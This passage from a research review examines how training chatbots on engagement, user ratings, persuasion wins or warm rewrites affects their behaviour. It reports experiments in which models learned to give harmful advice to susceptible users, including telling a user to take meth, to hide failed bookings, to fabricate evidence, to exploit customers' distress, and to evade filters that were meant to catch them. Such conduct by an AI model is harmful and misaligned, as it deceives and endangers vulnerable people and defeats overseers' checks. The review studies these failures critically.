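Attachment, however, increased. Participants became sadder over time when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even though the sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking something and wanting it. An engagement metric doesn't measure the two separately. Four weeks of conversation brought no measurable benefit to participants' mental or social health, and they did not find the relationship-seeking versions more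 helpful.

This study does not show that Meta's characters have the same effect. Participants had agreed to talk to the model every weekday, so their attendance is weak evidence of whether they would have come back by choice. Moderately relationship-seeking versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment.

Evidence over a longer period is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a rival service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to remain heavier users. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the isolation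 may have come first. Most of the original participants also did not return.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs from a selected group of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The rest of the conversation was over 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people deep in a conversation may invite such messages. But rewarding a model for continuing the chat would reinforce both kinds of reply, whatever the cause.

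Averages also hide what happens to a few people. Suppose one user in a thousand is in a crisis, and a new version makes that person send twice as many messages. If that person previously sent an average number of messages, depth would rise by 0.1%. The margins of error for depth in Meta's tests were between 1 and 5 percentage points, so nobody would notice the change. Even if someone did, it would look like a small success.

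### Is engagement a fair measure of entertainment?

Irvine and colleagues argue that developers of a chatbot built for small talk should optimise engagement, because the chatbot is meant to be engaging and entertaining. A joke or a role-play scene has no correct answer to check it against, and panels of judges are slow, expensive and subjective. Bored users can close the app. We judge novels and games partly by whether people want to continue, and few would say that a gripping novel exploits its readers.

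The characters also improved in ways most users would probably welcome. According to Nie and colleagues, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, and lecturing answers became less common. But annotators had labelled broken instructions separately and rewritten those answers, so although the results show that a team can pursue engagement and obedience together, they don't show that training for engagement makes characters more obedient.

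The comparison with novels is weaker for AI characters because a novel is the same for every reader and ends, while a character responds to whatever a lonely or distressed person writes, for as long as that person keeps typing. Nie and colleagues describe the product's purpose as "entertainment, social connections and well-being". Engagement is a reasonable proxy for entertainment, but people can send more messages while their friendships and well-being decline. Meta's published results don't measure either.

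Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what people use the characters for. If someone wants interactive fiction, returning the next day is fair evidence that the fiction was good. But a return visit from someone who wants company could mean that the character helped, or that it replaced a person who would have helped more. Asking users a few months later whether they were glad they had spent the time would help separate these cases, though it would miss people who had left.

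The argument from free choice is harder to apply to teenagers. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would halt teenagers' access to its AI characters "until the updated experience is ready" (Associated Press, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*, 2026). The company planned a separate version for them that would keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026). These limits would rule out romantic role-play, but developers could still train the characters to keep teenagers chatting for longer about the permitted topics.

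## Experiments that train models on simulated approval, sales and votes

Companies rarely disclose all the rewards they use, so outsiders can seldom be sure which one changed a chatbot's behaviour. In an experiment, researchers choose the reward, so they can trace side effects to it. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, because other language models usually simulate the people whose approval determines the reward.

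### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to please simulated users. In most cases, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so training never repeated one.

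After each round of training conversations, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which makes thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely without needing pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving. In the basic experiments, users' ratings were the only reward.

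| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about problems such as gambling or drug use | Support for the user's harmful wish | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip, table or event with a tool that always fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
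| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The original model had done little of this, apart from some poor advice on risky choices and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models. The largest of these has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

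In the booking conversations, users couldn't see the error message, so a false confirmation earned a good rating. The simulation didn't include the later moment when they would discover they had no booking. The behavior could also transfer between tasks, as a chatbot trained only to advise on risky choices consistently lied about bookings too.

### How training singles out 2% of users

Because few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rated harmful encouragement poorly, and only a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rated it highly. Each conversation began with background notes like those a chatbot's memory might hold. For gameable users, the notes included hints that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

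Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else properly. The researchers also gave a model trained with 10% gameable users two versions of notes about a fictional man who was three days off methamphetamine and struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it told him "you need a small hit of meth to get through this week". When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it praised him for staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

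The chatbot could target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to use it even faster. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from their later replies. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the rest. Deleting sensitive details from a chatbot's memory might therefore not prevent targeting.

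An example with made-up ratings shows why training favours this pattern and why it is hard to see in average scores. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper with everyone | 4 | 7.5 | 7.43 | 0% |
| Harmful with everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 | 100% |
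| Harmful only with gameable users | 9 | 7.5 | 7.53 | 2% |

Targeting has the highest average, so training moves toward it. A team that watched only the average would see a small improvement of 0.1 points, even though every gameable user now gets harmful advice. If therapy-style talk made up 1% of all conversations, two replies in 10,000 would be harmful, and someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have an 82% chance of finding no harmful replies. The harm becomes obvious only when a team breaks the results down by type of user, and it may not know which types to compare.

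The selection step also gives a small group of users disproportionate influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations count as thumbs-up. If gameable users are 2% of all users and their ratings for harmful replies all fall in that range, they supply almost a third of the positive examples. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) similarly reports that a small proportion of biased users was enough to make a model significantly less honest.

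### Remedies that failed and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and had given hiding them as an example of deception. In the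 therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones it missed.

Newer models have a similar weakness as judges. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could distinguish ordinary sales talk from pitches that exploited something a customer had disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble. Without special training, the best judges averaged about 62% accuracy, when guessing would score 50%. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79%. A filter built for the particular kind of manipulation might therefore have done better than a general-purpose one.

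Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The team used two sycophancy tests from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues and a common test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. Adding safety training made some models look safer than before, although the therapy chatbot remained harmful.

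Those tests ask a model to answer quiz questions, comment on poems or finish sentences. None of the prompts resembles a message from a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Having another model judge conversations like those used in training worked better, but only when the harm was blatant.

The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable check on its behavior. When the researchers asked for reasoning before each reply, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had not included any such reasoning. In the methamphetamine example, the reasoning also included the aim of validating the man's beliefs so that he would keep "coming back to therapy". Written reasoning may not reflect what drives an answer, so this passage is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate him.

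### Models trained to win customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for success in a simulated market instead of approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, using biographies of fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member compared two messages and chose one.

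In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate whichever message the majority chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. Every prompt included instructions to be honest as well as persuasive. The sales pitch had to be faithful to the product description, and the speech to the candidate's biography. The post was to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

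The table shows the results of training with text feedback. A gain of five points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original. The harm columns give the share of messages, before and after training, that GPT-4o flagged.

| Arena and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
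| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language, 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts, 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts, 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation than before. The changes were often subtle. One trained model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. The simulated buyers and readers saw only the two competing messages, so they couldn't recognize invented details and penalize them.

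In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. These pairings are misleading because the sales figures come from two different training methods and the election figures from two different models. The percentages are also relative to low starting points. Each test used 1,024 products, so a 14% rise in Llama's misleading pitches means about 27 instead of 23. By a rough calculation that treats messages as independent, only one increase in the table is clearly too large to be chance, the tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The other increases are more convincing as a group than individually.

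The measures of harm are also crude. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained a number not in the source. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate may use honestly. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the labels, but they checked only ten negative examples for each kind of harm, too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2%. A rate that size would be as large as some of the rates in the table.

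El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates again improved. Averaged over both models and both methods, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, relative to their starting rates. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Some of the original side effects therefore depended on who was in the audience.

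A test with 38 people supports the simulated gain in sales. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. But they reported only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the test doesn't show whether anyone was misled.

The small number of misleading pitches also casts doubt on the idea of a bargain between honesty and sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. Nearly all of the gain must have come from other changes, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. If so, a company could remove the false claims and keep most of the sales. El and Zou's argument that competing companies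 would race to the bottom also goes beyond their experiment, in which no rival adapted to the trained model.

### A courtroom experiment and a null result

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence that made invented claims easier to identify. A small Qwen model acted as the prosecutor, and a larger one acted as a juror and output its probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability over three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

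The two prosecutor models had to persuade a sceptical juror who began at 10%. They reached averages of 59% and 47% before training and 96% after 100 training steps. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks that were not part of their training. The tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror included both misleading ones and legitimate ones, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

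In this experiment, a prompt that listed forbidden tactics reduced their use by 6 to 14% before training, but the effect faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning reflected which tactics were forbidden, but the models still used them. This may explain why El and Zou's requests for honesty had so little effect, since the reward never depended on obeying them.

Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting the use of these tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter. Training the larger prosecutor on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini before applying the penalty reduced forbidden tactics by 60% and improved persuasiveness by 49%. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but hardly changed how they argued. The same Qwen model played the juror, identified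 the forbidden tactics and set the penalties, so the prosecutors may partly have learned what that model overlooks.

Not every experiment has produced such a shift. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward a business goal raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The training was shorter than Wei and colleagues' and the task was different, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

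### What carries over to real products

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that reliably turn out well. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from user feedback, and their results don't indicate how often it would. Deploying the chatbots to real people and retraining them on the responses would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

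A rise in manipulative messages also may not bring an equal rise in harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models in conversations with people in the United States, Britain and India about public policy, finance and health. Jiang and colleagues cite its finding that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

The models in both main experiments are small and old by current standards, but some newer models can also adapt their replies to a user's weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in the system prompt and compared their replies to customers with and without a vulnerability. Twelve of the models used distress or money worries to push the sale. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the assistant cited the customer's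 tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

These models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that training on user feedback would produce the same behaviour. But reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, and many models can evidently behave this way. The behaviour isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models tested, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

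Developers also combine user approval with other rewards, which should weaken the effect but may not prevent models from targeting gameable users. Suppose the reward is 70% quality and 30% user approval. A proper reply scores 0.8 on quality and a harmful one 0.5. Gameable users give the proper reply 0.1 and the harmful one 1.0, while other users give them 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful reply then earns more total reward than the proper one with gameable users (0.65 to 0.59) but less with everyone else (0.41 to 0.74). If the quality reward gave the harmful reply zero, the proper reply would earn more with both groups. The result therefore depends largely on whether the other rewards can detect subtle manipulation, which the filter in the booking experiment could not.

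Real products share some features with these simulations. People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, and they can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf. A chatbot with memory may also have a lot of information about the person rating it, which it could use to tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses. It normally has no such information about paid annotators.

Real feedback also comes disproportionately from certain users and conversations. Han and colleagues found that when Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A dependent user's approval could be a particularly poor guide for training in those conversations. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused.

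The April 2025 GPT-4o update shared two features with Williams and colleagues' experiment, rewards based on users' clicks and changes to memory. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether the updated model flattered some kinds of users more than others, so outsiders can't tell whether it targeted certain users.

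## The Oxford experiment on training models to sound warm

In the previous experiments, models learned from a reward for pleasing people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher instead trained five models only to imitate warmer answers. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals, and the difference was usually larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. The study is the most direct test of whether training for a friendly tone can by itself make a model less accurate.

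The title of an earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), made a stronger claim than the published title, which says only that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy. According to the published article, other ways of making a model warm may not have the same effect.

### How the models became warm

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling that it is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. The idea comes from social psychology, which treats warmth as one of the main dimensions on which people judge each other. To score it automatically, the team used a measure called SocioT Warmth, which relies on the old language model GPT-2. In outline, it is

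warmth = log P(text after "My friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

where P is the probability GPT-2 gives to the text. The full measure also contrasts a lover, mentor and idol with an enemy, examiner and dictator. A high score means that the text sounds like something a close or admired person would say. Human raters confirmed that the trained models' answers seemed warmer than the originals'.

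The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The team sampled 1,617 conversations, balanced across six types such as factual questions, creative writing and refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 answers as if the user's closest friend were speaking. The researchers instructed it to show empathy, validate feelings, reassure the user and say "we", while keeping every fact unchanged and adding little length. They compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals to check that the rewriting had worked.

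The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

### Questions with moods and mistakes attached

The tests used four sets of questions with known answers: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medical exam questions (MedQA), reworded as if the user were asking about a relative. There were 125 conspiracy questions and 500 in each of the other sets.

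The researchers asked each question on its own and with an added remark. In the remark, the user was sad, angry or happy, felt close to the model, looked up to it, treated it as a tool, or said that the answer mattered a lot or very little. They asked each version with and without a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", which made 18 versions of every question. GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample, it agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time.

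On questions without added expressions of emotion or false beliefs, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, or about 60% relative to the original models. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. It grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and 11 when they stated a false belief, but shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. In one example, the warm Mistral model answered a question about Hitler's death by saying that many people believed he had escaped to Argentina and that declassified US documents supported the idea.

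The preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues gives results for each model. The table shows error rates before and after warmth training, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Question alone | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.3% → 29.5% | 28.9% → 41.9% | 33.3% → 38.5% | 33.6% → 48.6% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% → 32.1% | 18.3% → 27.5% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 25.5% → 39.4% |
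| Qwen-32B | 17.3% → 27.0% | 18.4% → 39.3% | 21.1% → 34.3% | 23.2% → 50.7% |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% → 26.3% | 21.5% → 32.9% | 28.3% → 32.7% | 28.1% → 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% → 12.2% | 9.3% → 11.6% | 10.6% → 17.4% | 10.8% → 17.7% |

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm models, but that range describes the worse cases rather than the typical one. Averaged over the tasks, errors rose by 10 points or more in only a little over a third of the 90 combinations of five models and 18 versions. Nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. A university announcement by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate", which does not distinguish percentage points from percentages. In the worst combination, Qwen's accuracy fell from 77% to 49%, a drop of 27.5 points, or 36% in relative terms.

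The effect of sadness also varied by model. When users expressed sadness, the gap grew much wider in both Llama models and Qwen, but in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o it was smaller than when users added no remark. A developer therefore couldn't predict from the average how a particular model would respond to someone in distress.

The preprint estimates that when users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11.0 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was already 7.6 points higher when users stated no false belief, so only the difference, about 3.4 points, is extra sycophancy.

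### What each control rules out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses.

The researchers first tested general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The larger models are therefore unlikely to have simply lost knowledge or safeguards. But the responses in these tests are a letter, a number or a refusal, which leaves little room for friendly conversation, so a model could do well on them and still give worse answers when chatting.

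The second analysis tested whether answer length explained the gap in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original answers 877, and the error rate fell by 0.32 points for each additional 100 characters. The 143-character difference would explain only about half a point of the 7.4-point gap. After adjusting for length, the gap was still 7.0 points.

For the third, the team trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm versions in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. But warm and cold answers differ in more than warmth, and a direct, concise style may help with quiz questions. The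 GPT-4o comparison is also less even, because cold training was unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for it.

Finally, they gave the same three original models a system prompt asking for warmth. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after training. In the preprint, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4 points on plain questions and 10 when users were both sad and mistaken. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost 4 with sad and mistaken users. A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so forgetting can't explain Qwen's losses.

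### The comparison that was missing

None of these controls trained a model on the original ShareGPT answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in October, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One version used the original answers and another used warm rewrites based on the Oxford instructions. The table shows the three models' average change in score, in percentage points, on the factual tests that both studies used.

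| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Rewriting the answers to sound warm made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, meaning the training conversations were unlike the tests. Older versions of ChatGPT wrote the ShareGPT answers, so a newer model trained to imitate those answers may get worse whatever their tone.

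This is a serious objection to the Oxford result for small models. It is weaker for the larger models, which kept their general abilities. Three of these lost little or nothing when the Oxford team trained them on cold versions of similar conversations. Shi and colleagues also trained more heavily, with about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate.

The reply also doesn't test the part of the Oxford result that matters most for sycophancy. In its sycophancy test, models give opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. The three models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time before any training, which left little room for an increase. The researchers did test how models respond to emotional users, but they didn't run that test on the models they had trained on ShareGPT.

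The disagreement could be settled by fine-tuning the five Oxford models on the unrewritten answers, with the same settings, and asking them all 18 versions of each question. If the resulting models did as badly as the warm ones with sad and mistaken users, warmth would not be the cause.

### Why warmth and accuracy might be linked

Ibrahim and colleagues began with research on how people soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other to keep relationships pleasant. If warm words and softened truths appear together in the text that models learn from, training a model to use warm words may also make it more likely to soften the truth.

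Another possibility is that preference training creates the link, because raters reward warm answers even when they are wrong. All five Oxford models had been through both kinds of training before the experiment, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the same warmth training to models without preference training would help distinguish them. Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy was present before preference training somewhat supports the first explanation, although older assistants had written many of the examples in that case.

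*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) offers evidence that the link often exists without any new training. It describes a test of 13 small open models that played characters with different personalities. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters also tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, they tended to be less sycophantic (−0.48).

The rewritten answers could also be at fault. GPT-4o may have softened some facts despite its instructions, and a check of 50 answers could easily have missed this. If 2% of the rewrites had changed a fact, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 36% of the time. Even if every rewrite was accurate, the rewrites taught the models to validate users' feelings, and the models may have extended this to users' beliefs. That would be a form of transfer, and it would depend on how this experiment defined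 warmth.

### How far the result reaches

The main experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas companies also use reinforcement learning, where rewards for accuracy could offset some of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect many makers of companion apps to rely on simple fine-tuning like theirs. They also note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. But companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than the experiment did, and many of their users want personal advice, which can't be graded against known answers.

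All five models date from 2024. Queen and Zou found that many older results about sycophancy and deception have largely faded in newer models, so the size of this effect in current models is uncertain.

The measurements also have weaknesses. When Shi and colleagues tested which of two answers was more empathetic, the GPT-2 measure agreed with human judgements in 31% of comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 80%. Empathy is only part of warmth, and the Oxford team had its own human ratings, so this casts more doubt on the precise warmth scores than on whether the models became warmer. The team also excluded refusals except on conspiracy questions, and this may have slightly inflated the gap between the original and warm models. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50, so the warm model answered some questions that the original had refused.

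Ibrahim and colleagues cite the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a sign that the trade-off already affects real products. The case supports this only loosely, since OpenAI blamed a new reward based on user feedback, along with other changes, rather than training for a warmer tone.

### Keeping the warmth and losing the errors

The easiest remedy is a better system prompt. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Below, "facts" is the average score on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and "empathy" is GPT-4o's rating out of 5 for answers to people seeking counselling.

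| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini: facts | GPT-4o-mini: empathy | Llama-8B: facts | Llama-8B: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotional language | 76.9% | 3.7 | 65.2% | 3.5 |
| Moderately warm | 77.2% | 4.2 | 65.2% | 4.0 |
| Emotional connection above all | 75.8% | 4.7 | 63.2% | 4.7 |
| The Oxford warmth prompt | 72.0% | 4.3 | 56.6% | 4.7 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 78.3% | 3.8 | 68.8% | 3.8 |

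The moderate prompt raised empathy by half a point without lowering the average score on these three tests, although GPT-4o-mini's score on mathematics problems fell by almost 4 points. Even the prompt that put emotional connection above everything else lowered scores much less than the Oxford prompt did, with equal or higher empathy scores. The Oxford prompt has the model chat informally, like the user's closest friend, and that kind of closeness may do more damage than empathy does. Part of GPT-4o-mini's loss came from the scoring, because this version of TriviaQA required an exact match and a chatty paraphrase counted as wrong. These results are encouraging, but the tests of fact didn't include sad users with false beliefs, for whom the Oxford team found some of the largest gaps.

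Changing the training data had a less clear effect. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the same kinds of task as their tests. Training on warm answers to these lowered scores on the three tests of fact by only 0.6 points on average. But it also added much less empathy than the ShareGPT rewrites had, 0.14 points in Llama instead of 0.81. The losses may have shrunk partly because the models gained less warmth, and training on similar tasks would help with the tests anyway.

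The same warm training lowered scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models stay honest when asked to promote false claims. Another version, which matched its tone to the subject, such as by being direct about mathematics and firm with mistaken users, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm one. Using the same warm tone for everything therefore seems to make models less honest.

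The team also tried reinforcement learning once, on a small Qwen model, with a reward mainly for empathy. The model's counselling score rose from 3.6 to 3.9, while its scores for general knowledge and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The reward included a judge's rating of accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers. A reward that checked facts against such answers might do better, but nobody has yet published such a test for warmth.

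In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy inside a model. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In Llama 2 7B, the patterns for warmth and sycophancy overlapped, so steering against one also steered against the other. They changed the coordinates to give each trait its own axis, which let them adjust each trait independently.

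| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, separate axes | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

The new method recovered some of the warmth, but the model remained much colder than it had been at the start. Raising warmth alone barely changed sycophancy, which was already so high that it could hardly rise further. The experiment used one old model and didn't measure factual accuracy.

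Companies have run into the same difficulty. After testing its Claude 4.5 models on real conversations, Anthropic described a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic added training data on personal guidance for Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. It was also less sycophantic on other subjects. However, a less sycophantic model may also be less warm. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, and some users found it cold.

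## Warning signs that can be checked before release

The Oxford team found some of the largest errors in its warm models when it added sad remarks and mistaken beliefs to its questions. Ordinary tests leave out such additions, so a developer who relies on those tests can release a shifted model with good scores. Several newer methods search the training data or the finished model for shifts nobody has thought to name. Others measure one known trait more closely.

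### What the data and the reward favour

The easiest check is to read the instructions that define a reward. In the experiment at Meta, the supportiveness rubric explicitly favoured answers that "validate" the user, so a careful reader could have predicted that the model would agree with users more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest auditing the rubrics that automated judges use.

Preference data come with no instructions describing what they reward, so a developer has to work this out from the choices. Sharma and colleagues began with a list of features suggested by Claude 2, so they could find only traits on that list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a table.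 In seven datasets, a small number of recognisable features accounted for most of what people's choices rewarded.

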